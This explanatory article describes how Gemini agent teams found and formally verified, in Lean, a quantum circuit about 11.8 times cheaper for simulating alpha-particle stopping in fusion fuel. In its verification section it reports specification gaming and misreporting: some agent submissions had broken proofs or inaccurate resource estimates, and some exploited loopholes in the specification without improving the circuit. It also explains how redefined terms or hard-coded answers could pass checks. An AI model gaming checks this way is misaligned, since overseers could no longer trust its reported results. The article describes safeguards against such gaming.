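|---|---|---|
| Walk steps | 1,744,784 × 5.5 | 9.60 × 10⁶ |
| Toffoli gates | walk steps × 24,980 | 2.40 × 10¹¹ |
| T gates | Toffoli gates × 4 | 9.59 × 10¹¹ |
| Spacetime cost | T gates × 5,650 logical qubits | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ |

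### Why the published totals differ

Readers of the older study may find much larger numbers. The introduction to the 2023 preprint gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ Toffoli gates for an alpha particle in deuterium. Shirobokov and colleagues calculate 1.20 × 10¹⁴ from the 2024 version. Both figures cover all 500 runs.

The preprint's results and conclusion give the same range for an alpha particle in hydrogen, the system used for the baseline, so the mention of deuterium doesn't explain any of the gap. The preprint's deuterium example has a proton as the moving particle, ten times the density and 1,729 electrons, and its totals are far higher.

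| Source of the figure | System | Method | Toffoli gates, 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 preprint | Alpha particle in hydrogen | Quantum signal processing | 1.99 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2023 preprint and 2024 version | Alpha particle in hydrogen | Product formula | 1.40 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2023 preprint | Proton in deuterium | Quantum signal processing | 2.12 × 10²⁰ |
| 2023 preprint | Proton in deuterium | Product formula | 2.08 × 10¹⁷ |
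| Shirobokov and colleagues, from the 2024 version | Alpha particle in hydrogen | Quantum signal processing | 1.20 × 10¹⁴ |

The preprint's total, of order 10¹⁷ Toffoli gates, does not follow from its own formula and parameters. The preprint lists the same λ, 24,980 Toffoli gates per step and 5,650 qubits as the baseline. Its formula for the number of steps has an extra factor of 2, so those values give about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ Toffoli gates for the 500 runs. The stated total is more than 800 times higher. The baseline derivation starts from the 2024 version and does not discuss the discrepancy.

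The product formula is another way to simulate time evolution. It divides the time into short slices and, within each slice, alternates between the effects of kinetic energy and those of the electrical interactions. In the version that Rubin and colleagues used, each slice contains 17 pieces, and each piece requires about 57 million Toffoli gates to process every pair of electrons. In the preprint, this method appeared to need over a hundred times fewer Toffoli gates than quantum signal processing. Using the baseline's figure for quantum signal processing, the product formula instead needs 11.7 times as many, so Shirobokov and colleagues rejected it as a baseline.

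They therefore chose the lowest available figure. The new circuit's saving would have been about 150-fold against the product formula, which also needs 6,170 qubits, and nearly 20,000-fold against the preprint's total for quantum signal processing.

The product-formula estimate is also less certain. Rubin and colleagues estimated its error constant from simulations of two to four particles, then applied it to 218 electrons. They expected the resulting estimate to be too high. A better analysis could lower it, but it would have to shrink by more than a factor of 11.7 to fall below the baseline.

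### How fair the comparison is

The new paper's fusion baseline uses the 2024 study's formula and parameters unchanged, while two of its other baselines include later improvements. For the light-driven reaction, Shirobokov and colleagues lowered the published spacetime cost from 6.77 × 10¹⁵ to 4.98 × 10¹⁵ using a later result by two of the original authors. Without that update, the reported saving would have been 11.2-fold instead of 8.22-fold. For the drug-metabolising enzyme, recent improvements roughly halved the published figure.

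The update to the light-driven reaction removes an unnecessary factor of about 1.36 from the number of walk steps. The fusion formula never contained that factor, so the update would not have changed the fusion figure. The enzyme updates concern how a circuit is compiled into gates, and the paper does not say whether anything similar could shorten the older fusion circuit. If later methods halved that circuit's spacetime cost, the saving would drop from 11.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

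The baseline for the light-driven reaction comes from *Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer*, by Pocrnic and colleagues (2026). Their circuit stores the particles' positions instead of their momenta. It simulates 234 particles, close to the fusion system's 219, and takes about 90,000 T gates per step, compared with about 100,000 in the older fusion circuit. Its λ is 216,000 hartree, about an eighth of the fusion value. The two problems are not directly comparable, because the 2026 simulation uses a coarser grid and caps the interaction at short distances, both of which reduce λ. Shirobokov and colleagues also found that switching the fusion interactions to positions gave no net gain by itself. They do not report what the 2026 method would need for the fusion problem.

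The two fusion circuits also meet slightly different requirements. The older one simulates the Hamiltonian for any state its qubits can hold, while the new one has to be accurate only for states that obey the quantum rules for identical electrons. Real electrons always obey those rules, so the narrower requirement loses nothing of physical interest. It also gave the agents design freedom that the earlier circuit had not used. For the light-driven reaction, the researchers required accuracy for every state, to match the earlier work.

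The two calculations also define error differently. The preprint allows an infidelity of 0.01, a measure of how far the final state falls short of perfect overlap with the correct one. The new specification allows a distance of 0.01, which is stricter, but this barely affects the comparison because accuracy accounts for so few of the steps. The older figures are leading-order estimates that leave out minor operations, whereas the new count includes every T gate in the circuit. A full count of the older circuit would probably be slightly higher.

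Shirobokov and colleagues describe their baselines as the strongest earlier ones. The most recent resource estimate they cite for the fusion calculation is from the 2024 study, but someone may have published a lower one.

Nicholas Rubin, Tanuj Khattar and Ryan Babbush co-wrote both papers, so a misreading of the older circuit is unlikely, but the baseline did not come from an independent group. Outsiders can check the arithmetic from the published λ, step size and qubit count. Finding out how far a specialist could have improved the 2024 circuit by hand with 2026 methods would take much more work.

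## How the new circuit does the same task with fewer operations

Both circuits simulate the same Hamiltonian, store the 218 electrons and the alpha particle in 3,948 qubits, and use quantum signal processing to produce time evolution from walk steps. The new circuit builds each step differently. A step now takes about 40% more T gates, but λ is almost 13 times lower, so the circuit repeats the step far fewer times.

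Shirobokov and colleagues attribute most of the saving to two changes. The larger saving comes from applying the electrical interactions in a different way, using the electrons' positions and the rule that limits how many electrons can be in one place. The smaller comes from avoiding some repeated additions of the electrons' momenta.

### From momenta to positions

Rubin and colleagues had good reasons to describe the particles by their momenta. The leading programs for time-dependent density functional theory often do the same, which makes results easier to compare. The description also works as naturally for the alpha particle as for the electrons, and kinetic energy is simple to express in it because it depends only on momentum.

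The electrical interaction is harder to handle because it depends on the distance between two particles, which a list of momenta doesn't include. So the older circuit needs nearly two million momentum exchanges to describe each pair's interaction.

If the qubits store positions, the interaction between two particles is a single number determined by the distance between them. A Fourier transform converts between the position and momentum descriptions without losing information. An electron with one exact momentum has weights of equal size at every position in the box, and only their phase varies. Similarly, an electron at one exact grid point is an equal superposition of all the momenta.

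The quantum Fourier transform is a circuit that converts the weights from momenta to positions, and running it backwards restores the momenta. Each electron needs one small transform per spatial direction, so it takes 654 transforms to reach the position grid and another 654 to return.

While the electrons are on the position grid, the circuit applies their interactions with the protons, the alpha particle and each other. The kinetic energy and the alpha particle's repulsion from the protons stay in momentum form.

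This change halves each pair's contribution to λ, from 22.53 to 11.3 hartree. The paper doesn't derive the halving, but the numbers are consistent with a standard technique called potential shifting, which the team says it used in its circuit for the light-driven reaction. On the grid, the interaction energy of two unit charges ranges from about zero, when they are far apart, to about 22.5 hartree, when they are at the same point. Adding a constant to a Hamiltonian changes only the overall phase of the state, which no measurement can detect. A circuit can therefore subtract the midpoint of this range from the energy, which then runs from about −11.3 to 11.3 hartree.

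The system has 70,741 electron–proton and electron–electron pairs. Halving their contributions lowers their total from 1.59 million hartree to about 800,000. If nothing else changed, λ would fall from 1.74 million to about 950,000, and the circuit would need about 1.8 times fewer steps.

But each step would also take more work, because it would include the Fourier transforms and apply an interaction that varies as one over the distance. In *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) identify computing 1/√*x* as the bottleneck in position-based simulations of electrical forces, including those for inertial-confinement fusion. Shirobokov and colleagues found that the extra work in each step of the fusion circuit cancelled the benefit of the lower λ, so someone who made only the change to positions would have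 had little reason to keep it.

### How Pauli exclusion lowers lambda

The Pauli exclusion principle makes positions useful. Every electron has a spin, which can be up or down, and the principle allows at most one spin-up and one spin-down electron on any grid point.

The rule holds because swapping two identical electrons of the same spin must change the sign of the arrangement's weight. If both electrons are on the same grid point, the swap leaves the arrangement unchanged, so its weight must equal its own negative. The weight must therefore be zero, which means the arrangement cannot occur.

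The qubits can represent states that break this rule, such as one with all 218 electrons at one of the grid's roughly 250,000 points. Real hydrogen is never in such a state, but the older circuit's λ still covers it, because λ includes every pair separately and at full strength.

Suppose, for illustration, that each electron at a grid point close to a proton has an energy of −10 hartree. A circuit that treats the electrons one at a time adds 10 hartree to λ for each of the 218 electrons that might be there, or 2,180 hartree in all. But the Pauli exclusion principle allows at most two electrons at the point, so the energy from it can never go below −20 hartree.

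The new circuit treats all the electrons on the point together. If *n* electrons are there, the energy is −10*n*, which can be 0, −10 or −20. Adding 10 to each value gives 10, 0 and −10, or 10 × (1 − *n*). The added 10 is the same for every state, so it affects only the overall phase, which doesn't matter under the specification.

The circuit now has to multiply each part of the superposition by 1 − *n*. No gate can do this directly, since the factor is zero when *n* is 1, so the walk step averages two branches that gates can perform. In one branch, each electron on the point multiplies the weight by i, which turns its phase by 90 degrees. In the other branch, each electron multiplies the weight by −i, which turns the phase by 90 degrees the other way. With *n* electrons on the point, the average of the two branches is

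½ [iⁿ + (−i)ⁿ] = cos(π*n*/2).

| Electrons on the point, *n* | Branch with i | Branch with −i | Average, cos(π*n*/2) | Value needed, 1 − *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | i | −i | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −i | i | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The average is exact for zero, one or two electrons but wrong for three or more, and the error can be large. If all 218 electrons were on one point, the correct value would be −217, but the circuit would produce −1.

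The method works because of this error. λ has to be large enough to cover what the circuit does to any state its qubits can hold, including impossible ones. The correct interaction grows with every electron added to the point, so impossible states would largely determine λ. The cosine stays between −1 and 1, so in the example the point adds 10 hartree to λ however many electrons the qubits place there.

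The wrong values do no harm, because the specification requires accuracy only for states that obey the rules for identical electrons. The Lean proof shows that such states never have more than two electrons on a grid point. Time evolution can't turn an allowed state into a forbidden one, since swapping electrons doesn't change the Hamiltonian. For real electrons, the method is exact and uses none of the permitted error of 0.01.

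The qubits don't record which electrons are spin-up and which are spin-down. The specification requires the circuit to work for every division of the 218 electrons between spin-up and spin-down. The limit of two electrons per point holds for all these divisions, so the circuit does not need the spin information.

The circuit compares the position of every electron with the chosen grid point and turns the phase by 90 degrees whenever they match, without calculating *n* as a number. This turn needs only Clifford gates, so the comparisons probably use most of the subroutine's T gates. For the repulsion between electrons, the circuit checks grid points near a chosen electron instead of those near a proton.

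The older circuit described electrons by their momentum, which offered no comparable shortcut. Exclusion also limits how many electrons can have the same momentum, but their electrical energy depends on how close together they are.

The team's circuit for the light-driven reaction gives a rough idea of how much exclusion contributes. That circuit also works with positions, but it cannot use exclusion because it has to be accurate even for impossible states. Its number of walk steps fell by a factor of 2.7, from 8.93 million to 3.33 million, while the fusion circuit's fell by a factor of 12.8. The comparison is imprecise because the molecular simulation already limits the interaction at short distances, which leaves less to remove.

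### Dividing the interaction by distance

The circuit uses exclusion only for the part of the interaction that acts at short range. It divides the interaction where the energy of two unit charges is 1.4 hartree, which happens at a separation of about 0.6 Bohr radii. (In empty space the energy at that distance would be about 1.7 hartree. It is lower here mainly because the model leaves out the interaction's average over the repeating box.)

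Beyond this distance, according to Shirobokov and colleagues, the interaction is too weak for the saving to justify running the exclusion subroutine. This is partly because a circuit that goes point by point adds to λ for every grid point, whether or not an electron is likely to be there, whereas in a circuit that goes pair by pair, each electron adds to λ only once for each partner, since it can be in only one place at a time.

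Going point by point gives the lower λ close to a proton, where there are few grid points and the potential is high. If the grid has as many positions as the older circuit has momentum values, its points are about 0.21 Bohr radii apart, and roughly a hundred lie within 0.6 Bohr radii of a given proton. Doubling that distance would include about eight times as many points, most of them where the potential is weak. The 250,000 points in the whole box far outnumber the 218 electrons.

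The circuit therefore applies the long-range part pair by pair. Each pair of unit charges contributes 0.74 hartree to λ, about a thirtieth of the 22.53 hartree in the older circuit. The figure is close to half of 1.4, as expected from potential shifting. It is also close to the actual interaction energy of neighbouring particles in this hydrogen.

For the 70,741 pairs, the long-range part adds up to about 52,000 hartree, compared with 1.59 million for their whole interaction in the older circuit. The new λ is 135,600 hartree, so the short-range part, the kinetic energy and the alpha particle's interactions together account for about 83,000. The paper does not list these three contributions separately.

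### Keeping the total momentum between steps

The remaining change concerns the protons, which can be anywhere in the box and generally fall between grid points. To apply one proton's attraction, the circuit shifts all the electrons together until that proton would lie on a grid point, applies the interaction, and then shifts the electrons back.

A shift is easiest to make while the qubits hold momenta. Moving an electron multiplies the weight of each momentum by a phase whose angle is proportional to the momentum times the distance moved. Since all 218 electrons move by the same distance, their angles add up to one angle that depends only on their total momentum. The circuit can therefore compute that total and apply one phase instead of a separate phase for each electron.

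Adding up 218 momenta in three dimensions takes many gates. In earlier position-based versions of the circuit, each shift required computing the total momentum, using it, and then undoing the calculation to clear the ancillas. Each walk step had two shifts, one in each direction, so it needed four sums, which together used about a fifth of the T gates.

Most of this work was unnecessary, because the electrons' total momentum stays constant for part of each step. Kinetic energy doesn't change any particle's momentum. The repulsion between two electrons changes both their momenta, but one gains what the other loses. Only interactions with the protons and the alpha particle can change the electrons' total momentum, and the circuit applies those while the electrons are on the position grid.

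The final circuit keeps the total in 42 ancillas from one walk step to the next. Each step uses the stored total for the first shift, then clears it just before the electrons go onto the position grid. When the electrons return, the circuit computes the new total, uses it for the shift back, and keeps it for the next step. Each step therefore contains two sums instead of four.

This store takes 42 qubits, 14 for each of the three directions. Each electron's momentum in one direction has a value from −31 to 31, so the total for all the electrons lies between −6,758 and 6,758, which fits in 14 qubits, including one for the sign.

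The sums used a fifth of the T gates in each step, so halving the sums reduces the T gates per step by 10%. The 42 qubits added in exchange make up only about 1% of the circuit's total, so the spacetime cost falls. Without this exchange, a step would take about 157,000 T gates, and the overall saving would be about 10.7-fold instead of 11.8-fold.

### The final count

The new circuit divides a run into segments of one atomic unit of time each, so the shortest run has one segment and the longest has ten. Each segment takes 135,867 walk steps, only a few hundred more than λ. The extra steps bring the result within the permitted error. An average run of 5.5 atomic units takes about 747,000 steps. The longest run takes about 1.36 million, while the older circuit would need 17.4 million.

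Each step takes about 141,500 T gates. The paper doesn't break this figure down by subroutine. Setting up a run takes another 59,600 T gates, less than half as many as a single step, so it hardly affects the total.

The 390 ancillas, down from 1,702, have these uses:

| Use in the new circuit | Ancilla qubits |
|---|---|
| Total electron momentum, kept between walk steps | 42 |
| Phase-gradient register, prepared in each run | 48 |
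| Control and data qubits for the walk step | 87 |
| Workspace that all subroutines share | 213 |
| **Total** | **390** |

The phase-gradient register holds a state whose phase turns by an angle proportional to any number the circuit adds to the register. This lets a circuit make precise phase turns with ordinary addition instead of many separate rotations. The specification requires each run to prepare this state, so the count includes the operations that prepare it.

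More than half of the ancillas, 213 qubits, are workspace that all the subroutines share. Each subroutine uses as many of them as it needs and returns them to zero for the next one.

The qubits that hold the particles are now 91% of the total. With this way of storing the particles, even a circuit with no ancillas would reduce the number of qubits by a factor of only 1.43.

The table shows how these counts produce the overall saving.

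| | Earlier circuit | New circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ, in hartree | 1,744,784 | 135,600 | 12.9 times lower |
| Walk steps per run (average) | 9.60 × 10⁶ | 7.47 × 10⁵ | 12.8 times fewer |
| T gates per walk step | 99,920 | about 141,500 | 1.42 times more |
| Logical qubits | 5,650 | 4,338 | 1.30 times fewer |

The overall saving is the reduction in steps times the reduction in qubits, divided by the increase in T gates per step:

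12.8 × 1.30 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 11.8.

The rounded numbers in this line actually give 11.7. With more digits, the calculation is 12.84 × 1.302 ÷ 1.416 = 11.81.

The paper also gives a smaller saving of 10.9-fold, in text dated 9 November that describes a fusion circuit with 4,374 logical qubits and 1.52 times as many T gates per step as the baseline. These figures appear to describe a slightly earlier version of the same design, since the reduction in walk steps is also 12.8-fold. The 11.8-fold figure comes from the later count in the appendix, where the 500 runs have a combined spacetime volume of 2.294 × 10¹⁷, or 4.59 × 10¹⁴ per run.

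## How the agents found the circuit and how it was checked

A lower gate count is useful only if the circuit still performs the simulation. Programmers usually test a program by running it on many inputs and comparing the results with known answers. The fusion circuit is too large for that, so the Gemini 4 agents had to submit each circuit with a mathematical proof that it was correct.

### Where testing stops

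Khattar and colleagues put the limit for checking a general circuit on an ordinary computer at roughly 40 qubits. Faster computers would not raise it much. Deciding whether an arbitrary circuit matches its target is among the hardest problems in the class QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist even for quantum computers. But a designer who knows how a particular circuit works may still be able to prove it correct.

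An ordinary computer can also test some larger circuits, mainly those that do arithmetic. If a circuit uses only reversible logic gates, it turns each input string of 0s and 1s into a single output string, perhaps with its sign flipped, so the computer can follow one string at a time through hundreds of qubits. A program called kickmix does this, which allows fast tests on many inputs.

Shirobokov and colleagues used both tests and proofs for the arcsine function. The agents first tested circuits with kickmix and reached a spacetime cost of 498,168, about 217 times below the baseline. This was most of the eventual 290-fold reduction. They then switched to writing proofs in Lean and reached 415,200 with a circuit that kickmix could still have tested. The final circuit, at 369,800, puts some qubits into superposition partway through the calculation, so kickmix cannot test it.

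The whole fusion circuit could not go through a similar first stage because each walk step contains Fourier transforms. These create superpositions, so a program that follows one string at a time can't simulate the circuit past the first transform. The agents could test smaller parts, such as an adder, and use numerical calculations to look for promising designs, but only a proof could show that the complete circuit worked.

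### The fusion specification

For each problem, the researchers wrote a specification, a Lean file that states what a circuit must do and how to count its cost. The main requirement in the fusion file, which also defines the Hamiltonian *H*, is

‖W(ψ ⊗ 0) − e^(iφ) (e^(−i*Ht*)ψ) ⊗ 0‖ ≤ 0.01.

Here ψ is the starting state of the particles, 0 is the state in which every ancilla is zero, ⊗ combines the two, and W is the effect of the whole circuit. The expression is the size of the difference between the actual and ideal final states. The overall phase φ can take any value. The ideal final state has every ancilla back at zero, so information left in an ancilla also counts as error.

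This has to hold for every starting state that obeys the exchange rule for electrons and uses valid numbers. Six qubits, including one for the sign, have 64 patterns of 0s and 1s. These include both +0 and −0, and the specification excludes −0, which leaves 63 momentum values.

The circuit must also work for any arrangement of the protons, because protons in hot fuel are disordered. It must do so for every whole-number evolution time from 1 to 10 atomic units.

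The alpha particle's starting momentum can also vary, up to a speed of about 4 atomic units, so the proof covers slower particles too, including those near the Bragg peak, where existing models disagree most. But fusion reactions release alpha particles at about 6 atomic units, so the specification does not cover the first part of their path.

Other rules prevent the count from leaving out T gates that a circuit needs. Every ancilla starts at zero in each run, so a circuit cannot start with a useful state already prepared or keep one from an earlier run. Agents also had to break every operation down into Clifford gates, T gates and measurements. A measurement partway through gives a random result, and the gates after it must correct for that result so that the circuit has the same effect W every time. The count is based on the result that requires the most T gates.

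The specification requires a proof of correctness and cost for all 500 runs, and the proved total spacetime cost is exactly 229,357,900,876,653,900.

### How Lean can reason about a quantum program

Lean already had a large mathematics library, Mathlib, and a smaller one for quantum information. Shirobokov and colleagues added definitions of quantum programs and the resources they use, along with a version of Hoare logic, which computer scientists first developed for ordinary programs.

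A statement in Hoare logic has the form {Θ} P {Ψ}. For an ordinary program P, it means that if condition Θ is true before the program runs, condition Ψ is true afterwards. A quantum state can satisfy a condition partly, so the library gives each condition a value between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that a measurement would find it true. The statement then means that Ψ's value after the program runs is at least as high as Θ's value before.

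Proofs work backwards from the desired result. Suppose the program is a single gate that flips a qubit, and the desired result is "the qubit is 1". The condition needed beforehand is "the qubit is 0". If a measurement at the start would give 0 with probability 0.36, that condition has the value 0.36, and so does "the qubit is 1" after the flip. The library contains a rule like this for each kind of instruction, including measurements, forks and loops.

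An agent can prove what a circuit with a hundred billion T gates does without checking each gate, because the circuit repeats the same kind of step. The agent can prove what one step does, then what happens when the circuit repeats it. The total error is at most the sum of the errors from successive parts. The longest fusion run has ten segments, so if they share the permitted error equally, each can contribute up to 0.001.

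The library counts the gates in the same Lean description of the circuit that the correctness proof refers to, so an agent cannot prove one circuit correct and report the gate count of another. The team had to build the Hoare logic from scratch because Lean's existing tools for checking programs require that conditions can always be combined in certain ways, and quantum conditions sometimes cannot be.

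### What the agents submitted

The specification left blanks for the circuit, the number of ancillas and the proofs. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and the agents had to replace every such blank. They could check their work as they went, but a circuit counted only after it passed a verifier outside their working environment.

The verifier reran each submission in a clean environment and compared it with a frozen copy of the specification. The theorem and every definition it depended on had to match the researchers' version exactly. Otherwise, the agents could have kept the theorem's wording but redefined a term to make the theorem easier to prove. The proof also had to be complete and rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Finally, the cost it established had to equal the cost the agents claimed.

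Shirobokov and colleagues report that some submissions had broken proofs or relied on inaccurate resource estimates, and that the verifier or other teams' criticism filtered these out. Other submissions exploited loopholes in a specification without improving the circuit. A proof checker cannot catch such submissions because the theorem as written is true, so the researchers and agent teams had to revise the specification to close the loopholes.

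In the drug-metabolising enzyme problem, the circuit has to estimate an energy, and a fixed formula converts the final measurement into that estimate. The designer chooses the formula's constants, so if the specification had covered only the lowest energy, a designer could have written the answer into the constants and submitted a circuit with no gates. The researchers therefore required the same circuit and formula to work for every energy level within 0.1 hartree of the lowest. The fusion specification avoids this problem because it covers so many starting states that no single stored answer could be right for all of them.

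### Teams, a wiki and conferences

Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper* that the agents ran on a model called Gemini 4 Carbon. Each researcher set up and ran a separate team of agents. Some teams had one agent that kept revising a circuit. Other teams divided the work among agents that designed subroutines, analysed errors or wrote Lean proofs.

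The teams shared their work through a wiki with a directory for each problem. It held the best verified circuit, which any team could use as a starting point, and smaller pieces of Lean code that the verifier had checked. It also held notes on ideas labelled as verified, promising or dead ends. The notes were reviewed summaries, not proofs, although some cited a proof or a numerical counterexample.

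A new circuit normally had to use at least 5% fewer resources than the best one in the wiki to replace it, so the other teams did not have to keep adapting to small changes. A smaller reduction was enough if the new Lean code was at least 20% shorter, because shorter files compile faster and a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

Every four hours, the agents held a conference on a shared forum, where they asked questions, criticised one another's claims and proposed designs for other teams to try. The rules encouraged them to reply to each other instead of posting separate progress reports. A claim made in a conference did not count until a team proved it and added it to the wiki.

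In the fusion search, Teams 2 and 3 shrank a set of ancillas that several subroutines share as workspace. With suggestions from Team 1 in the conferences, they reduced it from 288 qubits to 231 over five successive records. Later records brought it down to 210. The paper lists 213 workspace qubits for the final circuit and doesn't explain the difference.

This is the paper's most detailed example of teams working together on the fusion circuit, but it accounts for little of the 11.8-fold saving. Removing 78 qubits from a circuit with more than 4,300 lowers its spacetime cost by less than 2%. The five records presumably contained other savings or much shorter code, since the narrower workspace alone would not have met the 5% threshold in the wiki's usual rules.

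To measure how much collaboration contributed, Shirobokov and colleagues traced each verified improvement to the source of its main new idea. Ideas from other teams accounted for 13% of the gain for the fusion circuit, the lowest share among the three scientific applications, compared with 63% for the enzyme. Averaged across the three, 61% of the gain came from within a team, 15% from other teams' wiki entries or Lean files, and 24% from conferences.

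These percentages use a logarithmic scale, so halving the cost counts the same whatever the starting cost. If they applied to the whole 11.8-fold reduction, 13% would be a factor of about 1.4 and the other 87% a factor of about 8.6. But they cover only the part of the search after both the wiki and the conferences were in use. The team also warns that credit is often hard to divide, because one proof can combine ideas from several places. The percentages don't show what would have happened without collaboration, since a team might have found the same idea by itself later.

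Collaboration also saved work, which a count of new ideas may not reflect. One team proved in a note that a proposed shortcut could not work, which stopped two proposals from other teams. In another case, one team imported Lean code that another had proved, and a third reused it in a fusion circuit.

Teams exchanged ideas more often in the search for a circuit to simulate the light-driven reaction. Seven teams took part, and the lead changed eight times after Team 1's first run. The largest single improvement reduced the resources the circuit needed by 34%. Team 1 proposed it in a conference, and Team 2 refined it and proved that it worked.

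### What the researchers did

The researchers chose the problems, wrote the specifications, set up the agent teams and interpreted the finished circuits. 凤凰网 reports that they also supervised the agents' progress. According to the paper, they put their knowledge of physics and quantum computing into the specifications and did not suggest circuit ideas or steer the agents during the search.

The researchers' specifications still shaped what the agents could find. The fusion circuit's main saving relies on Pauli exclusion, which the agents could use only because the researchers required accuracy only for states that obey the exchange rule. For the enzyme, the researchers fixed the mathematical form of the Hamiltonian, so the agents could not look for improvements by changing it, as human researchers had done in several recent advances.

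Lean can confirm that a circuit is correct without making clear why it needs fewer gates, so the researchers studied the verified circuits to identify the main changes and compare them with earlier methods.

### The limits of the proof

The proof shows that the circuit simulates this Hamiltonian within the permitted error, using no more than the stated numbers of qubits and T gates. Readers who trust Lean's checking can rely on the proof without trusting the agents or following their reasoning, but they must still judge whether the Lean definitions correctly describe the Hamiltonian, the gates, and the qubit and T-gate counts. These definitions are much shorter than the proofs, but a mistake in the Hamiltonian would give a valid proof about the wrong system.

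Lean also cannot show that the Hamiltonian describes real fuel. The simulation holds the protons still and smears out the alpha particle's charge, and the proof does not cover how much these approximations change the stopping power. It also does not cover the preparation of the starting state or the final energy measurement.

The proof also covers only the number of logical qubits and T gates, not hardware questions such as which error-correcting code to use, how to arrange the qubits on a chip or how to move information between them. Shirobokov and colleagues suggest extending the specifications to these questions, so that agents could improve a circuit and its physical layout together.

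The 11.8-fold ratio also depends on the baseline, which Lean has not checked. Faisal expects independent researchers to want to check the comparisons.

A proved circuit may also need more calculation before anyone can run it. The circuit for the light-driven reaction needs 3,326,848 rotation angles for quantum signal processing. Its Lean proof shows that suitable angles exist and that short gate sequences can approximate them accurately enough, but it does not list the angles or the sequences. An ordinary computer could find the angles in time that grows only polynomially with their number, but nobody has done so for a circuit this large. The earlier circuit for the same reaction has the same gap. The fusion circuit also uses quantum signal processing, but the paper does not say whether its proof lists the angles.

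Google DeepMind has published the Lean library, the specifications and the verified circuits on GitHub. Outside researchers can rerun the proofs and, perhaps more usefully, examine the definitions. They can also try to improve the circuits under the same rules.

### Other AI searches for quantum circuits

Several other groups used AI agents to design quantum circuits in late 2026. In October, researchers at Harvard and Anthropic published circuits they had checked with an automated evaluator. An evaluator scores each candidate by running or analysing it, which is usually faster than writing a formal proof. This makes it practical to try many designs, as long as the evaluator can check them.

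In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) also used an evaluator. They turned each circuit problem into a challenge for competing agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. They tested the evaluator before any agent submitted a solution, then froze it. Agents submitted notes with their programs so that people could follow the reasoning and later agents could build on it. The frozen evaluator and shared notes resemble the fusion project's frozen specification and wiki, and both projects depend on people getting the rules right at the start.

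Khattar and colleagues describe a similar search in which more than 100 people, most with no background in quantum computing, used AI coding agents to roughly halve the number of Toffoli gates in an earlier group's circuits. Participants could test the circuits on an ordinary computer, so they could tell whether a change worked without understanding all the theory.

*Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (Lahiri and Marquardt, 2026) covers circuits that error correction requires, such as those that prepare a logical qubit. A language model repeatedly revised a program that generates the circuit, and a verifier checked the result against every fault in a defined set. These circuits use only Clifford gates, so an ordinary computer could check them exhaustively without a Lean proof.

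Other researchers have also begun to use Lean for quantum programs. Shirobokov and colleagues cite two examples from October 2026. The QEDIA project built a similar Hoare logic, and in K. Endo's approach, described in *Reducing Trust Cost in Quantum Application Development Using AI*, people also review the specification while a machine checks the proof.

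## What a full calculation would now need

Calculating one stopping power takes 500 runs of the circuit, fifty at each of ten evolution times. The table compares the old and new circuits for a single run and for the full set. Shirobokov and colleagues give most of the figures, and the rest follow from their counts of walk steps and T gates.

| | Earlier circuit | New circuit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
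| Logical qubits | 5,650 | 4,338 | 1.3 times (23%) |
| T gates, average run | 9.59 × 10¹¹ | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 9.1 times |
| T gates, longest run | 1.74 × 10¹² | 1.92 × 10¹¹ | 9.1 times |
| T gates, 500 runs | 4.79 × 10¹⁴ | 5.29 × 10¹³ | 9.1 times |
| Spacetime cost, average run | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Spacetime cost, 500 runs | 2.71 × 10¹⁸ | 2.29 × 10¹⁷ | 11.8 times |

Only the T gates add up over the 500 runs. A machine can reuse its qubits each time, so the full calculation needs 4,338 logical qubits, the same as a single run.

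Of those qubits, 3,948 hold the particles, and the agents can't reduce that number because the specification fixes how the particles are stored. Removing all of the other 390 would lower the spacetime cost by only 9%, so any further large saving would have to come from using fewer T gates.

### Why the paper reports an average run

The 2024 study gave totals for all the runs together. Shirobokov and colleagues prefer an average per run because it better reflects the size of the circuit that a machine has to execute in a single run. The machine must protect a quantum state throughout each run. It then measures the alpha particle's energy, and the next run starts afresh, on the same machine or another one. The saving is 11.8-fold whether it is calculated from the totals or the averages.

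The average number of T gates per run understates how capable the machine must be. The calculation's fifty longest runs each simulate 10 atomic units of time and take 1.8 times as many T gates as the average.

The total also depends on the number of samples at each evolution time, assumed so far to be 50. Rubin and colleagues expected a range of 10 to 100. The new circuit's total spacetime volume would be 4.59 × 10¹⁶ with 10 samples and 4.59 × 10¹⁷ with 100. Small samples can be unreliable because a moving particle occasionally passes very close to a nucleus and gets a large, sudden push. A good average has to include these rare collisions, but the few that appear in a small sample can dominate its scatter.

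### What the count leaves out

Shirobokov and colleagues treat state preparation and the final energy measurement as negligible and leave them out, without giving a figure for either. Preparation would have to take about a billion T gates to add 1% to an average run. They also leave out both steps for the light-driven reaction, but there they cite a 2026 study in which time evolution took orders of magnitude more computation than preparation.

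Preparing the starting state can matter more in other problems. To find the lowest energy of the drug-metabolising enzyme, a quantum computer has to start from a state that only approximates the right one. If that state has a 50% chance of giving the right energy level, the calculation takes two runs on average, but the enzyme figure counts only one run. The fusion protocol avoids this problem because it doesn't have to find a particular energy level.

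A real machine would also need qubits beyond the 4,338. An average run uses up about a hundred billion magic states, which the machine prepares in dedicated areas called factories. The machine also needs space for routing, which means moving information between distant qubits. The amount of space depends on the error-correcting code and the chip's layout.

Nobody has published the number of physical qubits or the running time that this circuit would need. Such estimates can change greatly. For a better-studied problem, breaking a 2,048-bit RSA encryption key, Shirobokov and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate of 20 million physical qubits and a 2025 estimate of less than a million. *Partially Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation for Megaquop Applications* (2026) cites a 2026 design by Webster and colleagues that lowers the figure to 100,000 by using a different family of error-correcting codes.

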